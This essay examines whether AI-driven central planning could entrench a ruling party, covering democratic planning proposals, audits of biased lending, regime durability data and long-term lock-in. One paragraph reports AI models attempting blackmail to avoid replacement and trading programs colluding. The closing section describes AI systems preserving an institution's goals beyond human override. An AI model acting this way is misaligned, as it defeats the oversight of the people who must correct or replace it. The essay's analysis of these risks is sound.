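In China the party decides which technologies to favour, and voters can't remove it if it chooses badly. But the mathematics of planning works just as well if voters choose the objective, which is the best reason to doubt that AI planning must serve a ruling elite. A computer may even make democratic control easier. Molotov's commission never had to write down how much a famous name was worth, but a planning program can't run until someone has put a number on each priority. Citizens could read those numbers, argue about them and vote to change them.

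Markets don't treat people equally either. Cockshott and Cottrell (1993), in *Towards a New Socialism*, point out that rich consumers have many times the "votes" of poor ones over what firms produce. Some scarce things also reach people without prices. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (New Left Review), gives the example of organ donation, where the economist Alvin Roth worked on ways to match donors with patients.

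### Proposals for democratic planning

Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Cottrell, an economist, describe one of the most detailed schemes. Workers would earn labour tokens for their hours and spend them in shops, where planners would adjust prices until supply roughly matched demand. The planners would then divide each good's price by the hours of labour needed to make it, including the labour that went into its materials. A coat that takes 10 hours and sells for 12 tokens has a ratio of 1.2, while a hat that takes 3 hours and sells for 2.4 tokens has a ratio of 0.8. If the average for all goods is 1, the planners would order more coats and fewer hats. Shoppers would therefore influence production without private owners seeking a profit. But the scheme needs fairly equal incomes, and planners can't use prices to judge demand for goods that nobody makes yet.

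Voters would settle the largest questions directly, with public spending expressed in hours of work per week so that people could understand it. Suppose a budget can change by at most 10 per cent a year, and 55 per cent of voters want more spent on health while 45 per cent don't. The majority is 10 points, so health spending rises by a tenth of the maximum, or 1 per cent, and taxes adjust automatically to pay for it. Professional economists would draw up several versions of the detailed plan, and a jury of citizens chosen by lot would pick one.

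Cockshott and Cottrell don't rely on elections to remove bad planners, because they think elections favour the rich and well educated. They also dismiss the right to recall officials, which Stalin's constitution included "without noticeable effect". Their model is ancient Athens, where citizens chosen by lot served on the city council for a year and then left. A party can't hold on to seats that a fair lottery fills. But the economists who draft the plans could stay for decades, and if they offer a jury three plans that all call for more steel, the jury can't choose to make less.

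A more serious problem is that they want the majority to be "unchained by the rule of law", so that it can take over private property. Someone the majority disliked would then have no court to protect her. She also couldn't set up a firm and buy her own machines, because the plan would allocate them all.

Phillips and Rozworski (2019), in *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued*, admire Walmart's logistics but not the company. According to *People's Republic of Walmart*, Ebb Magazine's review of their book, they want to nationalise and democratise such firms and end their authoritarian treatment of workers. The Baffler notes that one of their chapters is titled "Nationalization Is Not Enough". That seems right, because if the state simply took over Walmart, a minister would inherit the headquarters' power over its staff.

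Morozov prefers a design by the economist Daniel Saros that has no central planning board. Before each production cycle, consumers would use a digital identity card to list what they wanted in a General Catalogue, and worker-run producers would use these lists to order their inputs. Consumers would get bonuses for keeping to their lists. Morozov rejects any system that makes services depend on people's public behaviour, but a catalogue linked to everyone's identity would hold much of the data needed to build such a system. Saros concedes that the system's administrators, and the scientists who judge which resources are scarce, would keep some of the power that bureaucrats had.

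In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Aaron Benanav of Cornell University proposes keeping more of the market. Firms would trade with one another and control their operating budgets, but they couldn't turn surpluses into personal income or use them to expand. An Investment Board for each industry would decide which large projects to fund. Its members would be technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. A public database called the Data Matrix would help people forecast the effects of each option, and citizens and firms could petition to change what it measured. The database would have no power to decide. Leaving decisions to the boards is sensible because voters can remove their members.

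In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Morozov objects that people discover what they want from AI by using it, so he would rather have many separate projects run by cities, cooperatives and movements. Benanav replies that someone still has to choose between them. If education has 100 million points to invest and one AI system takes 30 million of them, other school projects will have to wait. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov answers that values set by distant committees would feel imposed, and that Benanav never explains how his system would win public support.

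Benanav is right that scarcity forces a choice. But a firm whose board refused to fund it would have no other investor to try, so a faction that won control of the board could deny funding to its opponents' projects.

### Whether planners could influence the vote

Votes and juries can hold planners to account only if they are independent of the planners, and Hayek doubted that they could be. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he argued that people are free to decide what to do with their lives only because many independent owners control the means of production. A single body that controlled all the means of production would have "complete power over us", even if it acted in the name of society. *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2022) quotes another passage, in which Hayek says that whoever takes charge of the means must determine "which ends shall be served".

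An opposition that wants a different objective needs meeting halls, printers or servers, and supporters who can afford to lose their jobs. If the planning agency allocates all of these, it can weaken the opposition without tampering with ballots. If it would otherwise lose a vote by 52 per cent to 48, it can win by frightening or persuading one voter in 40 to switch sides.

Planners could also influence what consumers appear to want. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we minutes away from an AI-led Global Political Technocracy?* warns that an agency with complete knowledge of consumers could nudge them towards behaviour that suits the party in power. In Cockshott and Cottrell's shops, for example, planners could display certain goods prominently, wait for their prices to rise, and cite the higher prices as a reason to make more of them.

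Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy* (2025), add that the AI itself may not be neutral. They cite trading programs that tried to collude in simulated stock markets, and tests in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid replacement 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Researchers designed the blackmail tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a planning system would misbehave. Robson and Tosi argue more convincingly that politicians may promote AI planning for their own purposes, and that people who believe a computer can find the best plan will be easier to manipulate.

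Hayek's argument is strongest when one body controls everything, and weakens quickly when people have alternatives. Britain's National Health Service employs more than a million people, who can vote against the government without fearing for their jobs. DBx thinks the danger begins as soon as the state obstructs an owner's use of her property, but that claim is too broad to be useful, because it would apply to every country with building regulations. Venezuela's ruling party lost the repeat election in Barinas despite the extra food boxes, though a planner who controlled people's whole income would have far more influence.

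### Private firms with the same tools

Private firms could use AI to gain political power too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that large firms can lobby for favourable laws, and that firms whose AI systems search and summarise the news can influence what voters know. If AI reduces the rewards of education, people may also study less and take less part in politics. HotAir's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as warning that the risk of extreme concentration, "both economic and political", is very real.

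People mistreated by a private firm can usually leave more easily than people mistreated by a ruling party. A seller banned from the largest online marketplace will lose many customers, but she can still open her own site, which she could not legally do if a ruling party refused her a trading permit. Competition also helps her, because a rival marketplace can profit by taking on sellers the first one mistreats, while a ruling party can ban its rivals.

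The greatest difference between a firm and a ruling party is that the party may command the courts and the police, while the firm has to ask them to enforce its claims. In a passage that FEE (2015) reprints, Hayek accepted that private economic power can coerce people, but he thought it was "never control over the whole life of a person".

That was too confident. A mining company that is the only employer, landlord and shopkeeper in a remote town comes close to such control, and a firm with enough political influence can get the state to use force on its behalf. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

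### Publishing the objective and the shadow prices

If a government published its objective, voters could see any open favouritism, such as extra weight for one region's output. Samothrakis proposes an objective that is easy to understand, in which a plan's score depends on the need it meets worst. If people get 95 per cent of the food they should but only 60 per cent of the medicine, the plan scores 60, and extra food cannot raise that score.

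But his program also gives each citizen a "profile", a list of the goods she is meant to receive. Officials could write a more generous profile for a loyal region without changing the objective. The government would therefore also have to publish its data, so outsiders could run the program and check that they got the same plan. A party that controlled the press could publish one objective, use another, and stop newspapers from reporting the difference.

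Published shadow prices would show how much output the country lost through political favours. In the electricity example, voters could decide whether guaranteeing power to the loyal region's plant was worth the lost output. However, if officials had exaggerated the plant's productivity, the shadow prices would contain the same error and the guarantee would seem to cause no loss.

Private trade offers a check on the plan's shadow prices. If the plan values a unit of electricity at 2 roubles and factories are secretly paying 6, the planners have probably got something wrong. To avoid embarrassment, a one-party government could make the shadow prices a state secret and prosecute the factories.

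### Auditing the loan decisions

An independent auditor could look for favouritism that no single applicant would notice. With the 5-point bonus in the loan example, the state bank approves 38 per cent of the 200 loyal firms and 28 per cent of the 800 others. The gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor first has to ask whether it could be chance, which depends on its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would typically vary by luck:

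√(0.38 × 0.62/200 + 0.28 × 0.72/800) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The gap is more than two and a half times its standard error. If the bank treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred audits. But the auditor needs most of the records. With a random sample of only 20 loyal firms and 80 others, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the same gap would prove nothing. A bank could therefore release a sample of that size to seem open, with little risk of exposing any bias.

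Even a gap too large to be luck doesn't prove favouritism, because loyal firms might be better at repaying. The auditor should therefore compare firms with the same original score. Among firms that originally scored between 81 and 86, the bank approved all 20 loyal ones and none of the 80 others, a difference it would struggle to explain innocently.

The audit fails if the bias is already in the score. Suppose officials add the 5 points before the bank records anything, perhaps by treating membership of the party's business association as evidence of reliability. The auditor then sees that every firm, loyal or not, got a loan if its recorded score was above 86 and didn't if it was below. The 10-point gap remains, but the bank can say that loyal firms have better scores.

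The auditor might eventually detect the trick from repayments. In the example, 9.5 per cent of the loyal borrowers default, compared with 7 per cent of the others. This gap of 2.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.8, so it could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need roughly nine times as many loans to be reasonably confident. The bank could also hide defaults by giving loyal firms new loans to repay the old ones. And the firms it refused cannot show that they would have repaid.

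A credit score can be accurate and still pass on earlier favouritism. If officials have denied a critic permits and contracts for years, her firm may really be less likely to repay a loan. An auditor who looked only at the bank would find nothing wrong.

All of this assumes the auditor can find out which firms are loyal and publish the answer. A ruling party could appoint its own auditor, refuse to release its membership lists, or treat the question as an attack on the state.

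### Courts, rival suppliers and outside trade

An audit can reveal a pattern, but a rejected applicant needs someone who can order the bank to reconsider. A court could make the bank explain its decision and overturn it if officials had broken the rules. A court would help less if the rules themselves were biased or if, as with Henan's red codes, the harm was over within days. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that laws in fields such as finance and health may continue to require a way to contest decisions. Where the party appoints the judges, it can tell them which cases to reject, and the applicant may make herself a target by complaining.

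If she could go to a rival lender, she might not need to complain. If five lenders each have a 50 per cent chance of refusing her and decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 per cent. If they all use the same score, the chance is 50 per cent. Competition therefore protects people only if the lenders use separate models and data. Merger controls can help keep firms separate, and rules that let customers take their data elsewhere make it easier to switch. Neither measure would help much if the party appoints the heads of all five lenders or gives them a shared blacklist.

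The right to trade outside the system protects people even when nobody can find out why they were refused something within it. A family that got too little under the plan could still buy food if it had money, as many North Koreans did when the state's rations failed. But a trader needs premises, electricity and a way to take payments, and a party that controls those can close her business without banning trade.

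Private trade can also damage a plan made in good faith, if suppliers divert rationed goods to buyers who pay more. Even a well-meaning government would then have a reason to restrict it, and a government that wanted to punish its critics could give the same reason.

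## Whether AI could make a ruling party's control permanent

Courts and rival suppliers protect people only while the ruling party tolerates them, so how long the party stays in power matters a lot. One way to measure entrenchment is by how much the party's yearly chance of losing power falls. Small changes in that chance have large effects over decades. A party with a 3 per cent chance of losing power each year has about a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If the yearly chance falls to 0.5 per cent, its chance of lasting 50 years rises to about 78 per cent.

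| Chance of losing power each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |

These rates are illustrative, based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year. A party that would win every free election also has a low risk of losing power, so a long time in office doesn't prove that a party is entrenched.

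### How long party regimes last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) records when and how autocratic regimes ended in countries of more than a million people. It lists 280 such regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group the leaders come from, so one regime can outlast several leaders. The median regime lasted 14 years. Dominant-party regimes lasted about as long as a typical unbroken period of dictatorship, which has a median length of 23 years in one standard dataset. A median of 23 years corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of about 3 per cent, so the higher of the two rates above is close to the historical rate for party regimes.

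Military regimes were much shorter-lived, with a median of 8 years and a yearly failure rate of about 13 per cent, although they controlled the armed forces. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, explain that officers would often rather hand back power than see the army split. Regimes whose military founders later created a civilian party lasted on average three times as long as those without one. An obedient army may be necessary for a ruling party's survival, but force alone has kept few regimes in power for long.

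The most durable regimes came out of violent social revolutions, such as those in Russia, China and Cuba. Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* counts twenty of them since 1900, and 71 per cent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies. This implies a yearly risk of collapse of about 1.1 per cent for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4 per cent for the others. The book attributes the difference to early wars against the revolution's enemies, which left the survivors with a united elite, loyal security forces and no rival organisations. AI might achieve the last two without a war, by watching soldiers and stopping opponents from organising. It is less clear how AI would unite the elite, since that depends on ambitious politicians trusting one another.

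### How ruling parties lose power

Coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign invaders were involved in more than 60 per cent of the cases in which a dominant party lost power. These events usually stem from a split in the elite, a mass revolt, a fiscal crisis, a fight over the succession or pressure from abroad. Automated allocation could make each of these causes more or less likely.

Ruling parties hold their senior members together partly by letting them expect good posts later, so that someone who fails to win a ministry this year stays loyal. Even so, as *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* points out, single-party regimes sometimes fall to palace coups or violent rebellions. An automated system could make promises within the elite more believable, for example by paying each province a fixed share of the budget that no minister can withhold. But if the leader alone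 controls the system, he can cut off a rival's money, staff and electricity within hours. Senior figures who foresee this have a reason to move against him before they lose those resources.

Protest has become a more common cause of the collapse of autocratic regimes. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups brought down about a third of the autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests only 16 per cent. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for 9 per cent and protests for 23 per cent. The paper also reports that governments that used more online censorship, monitoring and internet shutdowns faced less protest the following year. In Cambodia, the number of anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 after the government tightened its control of the internet, though it had also used violence.

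In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay for a wider audience, the same three political scientists write that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25 since, and they attribute much of the increase to digital tools. Their working paper is rightly more cautious, because the link it found between digital repression and regime survival was small and not statistically significant. Fragile military regimes also became rarer from the 1980s on, which would have raised the average even without new technology.

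A government that controls supplies as well as information could send extra food or jobs to a restless town before protests start. But people would also blame the party for any shortage. If one national software system decides every delivery, a single bad update could empty shops in dozens of cities on the same day and give millions of people the same grievance.

In a fiscal crisis, the state can no longer pay the people it depends on. AI could help the state find unpaid taxes, forecast a shortfall early enough to deal with it, and direct cuts at the people least able to resist them. But if most of the state's income came from a few AI companies, a business failure or price war in that industry would damage the budget, as a fall in the oil price damages an oil exporter's.

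Succession is less dangerous for a party than for a personal dictator, since a party usually has other people who can take over. About half of all dictatorships continue after the dictator falls. An automated administration would keep paying wages and running trains during a leadership struggle, so no faction could win by bringing the country to a halt. Automation would also make the struggle more bitter, because the winner would need the losers less.

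Pressure from abroad is the hardest threat for AI to remove. A planning system could quickly switch factories to war production and keep the party's supporters supplied during sanctions. But it could not produce chips that the country doesn't know how to make, and a rival whose economy grew faster would eventually have more resources, including weapons.

Removing one of these dangers would still leave a party exposed to the others. Suppose that a party's yearly risk of losing power is 3 per cent, with 1 point each from revolt, elite splits and everything else. If AI made revolt impossible, the risk would fall to 2 per cent, and the party would still have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. In practice, one danger can increase another. A general is more likely to change sides when there are crowds in the streets, so stopping revolts would probably prevent some coups too.

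People may not gain much freedom even if the party falls. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, and that fewer than one in five forced breakdowns led to democracy. Whoever seized power would take over the registers, the scores and the delivery system, and might find them as useful as the old party did and keep using them.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

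Rulers who face no elections still have reasons to look after people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments care about citizens because citizens bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A state that relies on taxes gains from building schools, roads and fair courts, since these make people more productive. If AI did the work instead, the state would lose that reason to build them.

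An invented example shows how the incentive could disappear. A year of schooling costs the state 10 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 60. With a tax rate of 30 per cent, the state gets back 18 and gains 8. If AI halves what schooling adds to earnings, the state gets back 9 and loses 1. A government that cared only about its budget would close the school, even though schooling would still raise the pupil's after-tax earnings by 21.

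Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. About 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's state revenue comes from oil, so its government depends less on taxing its people. Taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine would take a large rise in that share as a sign that AI was having the same effect.

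But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

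Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt, as Oman's did. Norway avoided the resource curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over 300,000 dollars per person.

Drago and Laine object to relying on the fear of revolt for three reasons. The rulers would still have no economic reason to help people, they could return to repression once the danger passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones could end the danger permanently. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong replied that Norway and Congo, which Drago and Laine also use as examples, are too unlike each other to prove that good institutions made the difference. The same reader doubted that AI would become able to do every job without also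 becoming dangerous in its own right.

The point about Norway and Congo is fair, but it applies less to Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar incomes and kinds of rule. The oil states show that income from a resource allows rulers to neglect people, not that it makes them do so. AI could also make generosity more affordable. If keeping the population comfortable costs 20 and the state's income is 100, that takes 20 per cent of the budget. If AI raises the income to 1,000, the same comfort takes 2 per cent, and even a slight fear of unrest might make it worth paying for.

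A state that no longer needed its citizens' work could keep them out of poverty without giving them any power. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and the clinics and schools his government built probably helped him stay in power. Such a state could treat its citizens well for decades and then stop, and a strike would not force it to resume.

### Whether central control slows innovation

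A party that controls who gets credit, licences and contracts may make itself more secure but slow economic growth. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central control works well when a country is catching up, because others have already shown which technologies are worth having, but works badly once the country reaches the frontier. There, nobody knows which approach will succeed, so it is best to let many people try different ones.

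The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into space but fell behind in computing. Its planners concentrated microelectronics in one new city, Zelenograd, while in Silicon Valley engineers could leave one firm and start another. Frey sees a milder version of this pattern in Japan, where car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production methods, which helped less when the most important new products were software. French planning and Italian state firms also did well during the recovery after 1945 and poorly in the computer age. The US government, by contrast, broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T and pushed IBM to sell software separately from its machines, which let new firms in.

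Frey believes China is now repeating the mistake by steering credit and contracts towards politically reliable companies. Chinese officials who want to show results push for more patents, and firms respond by filing patents of little value.

Only the Soviet case involves a command economy. Japan, France and Italy were democracies with large private sectors, and their slowdowns had other causes too, such as ageing populations. The American military paid for much early computing and for the network that grew into the internet, so the government there did more than enforce the rules of competition. Frey's history is therefore decent evidence that innovation needs many independent attempts, but weaker evidence that it needs a particular political system. A ruling party can allow competition among firms while keeping control of the army and the banks, as China's mostly has.

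The economic loss from getting this wrong builds up slowly. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 4 per cent a year reaches 324 after 30 years. At 2.5 per cent a year it reaches 210, about 35 per cent less.

A ruling party might still choose the slower path, for the same reason that Acemoglu and Robinson's elite blocks a profitable reform. Suppose that tight control cuts its yearly risk of losing power from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent and cuts growth from 4 to 2.5 per cent. After 30 years, the party has a 40 per cent chance of still governing on the faster path and an 86 per cent chance on the slower one. If the economy starts at 100, multiplying its final size by the chance of still being in power gives 130 for the faster path and 180 for the slower one. The slower path scores higher as long as control keeps the yearly risk below about 1.6 per cent. Control might not keep the risk that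 low, because slow growth angers people and leaves the army with worse weapons than its rivals. Some governments already hesitate for this reason. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, one strategy is to keep the internet fairly open so as not to frighten investors, and to drown out critics instead of silencing them.

AI that does research itself could reduce the penalty. A planner who can afford ten projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, has a 40 per cent chance that at least one will work. If AI makes research so cheap that the same budget covers a hundred, the chance is over 99 per cent, and it hardly matters that the planner is bad at choosing projects. A party could also copy some of what Silicon Valley does by setting up rival teams of AI systems inside a state institute, each with its own research budget.

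The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently, which is unlikely if one model proposes them all. Many ideas also need to be tested physically or find a customer, and software can't speed up those steps nearly as much. The party would also have to tolerate the results. A cheap way to send untraceable messages might be a brilliant invention, but a research institute run by the party would have good reason to suppress it. Automated research would therefore probably help most in fields like materials and medicine, where discoveries seldom threaten anyone's hold on power.

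The party could also go on copying other countries' inventions, but only while those countries remained free to experiment.

### Arguments for a lock-in of centuries or longer

Some writers think that a regime with advanced AI could last far longer than any in history. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early case for this in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argued that totalitarian states rarely fell to their own people. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed and could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours. New technology might also solve the problem of succession, by extending leaders' lives or helping them choose loyal heirs. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise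 within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he acknowledged that this was a guess.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) extends the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. It lists what has brought down stable institutions in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social or technological change that favours new values, and argues that AGI could deal with each.

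Finnveden and colleagues argue that it is technically possible for an institution to use AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years or more, though they do not claim that this is likely or desirable. First, the institution could preserve its goals exactly, because computers can correct errors in stored data. If each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, keeping three copies and trusting the majority cuts the chance of error to about 0.03 per cent, and keeping five cuts it to about 0.001 per cent. Second, AI systems that shared those goals could carry them out without growing old or losing interest, and could consult stored copies of earlier systems when a new situation came up. Third, if the institution already had overwhelming military and economic power, nobody could disrupt it.

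The claim about stored data is sound, but an exact copy of a goal does not settle what the goal means. "Keep the party in power" is clear enough today but would be much less clear after two centuries in which the party had split, merged and changed its name. A stored AI could rule on the meaning, but the people and systems bound by the ruling would have to accept it for it to have any effect.

Overwhelming power is a larger assumption. Riedel's own definition of lock-in, which *What is lock-in?* quotes, requires a single body that makes the highest decisions for the whole world and has values that do not change. A party that governs one country is far from meeting this definition, and its neighbours will have AI too.

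No one can test claims about very long time spans either, since the data on autocratic regimes cover only 65 years. A regime with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of ending would be far safer than any type in the data, yet it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of one in a million from all causes together, including ones that nobody has thought of. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in his essays about this century's importance, but he later called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes.

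To make its control permanent, a ruling party would also have to be willing to give up the ability to change the AI system's objective. If the leaders kept that ability, their successors, or anyone who overthrew them, could change the objective too. But if nobody could change it, the leaders would have handed their power to a machine that would keep following their old instructions even after they changed their minds. Most politicians would probably keep a way to override the system. Each generation of leaders would then have to be trusted with the override, and one of them might use it to end the party's control.
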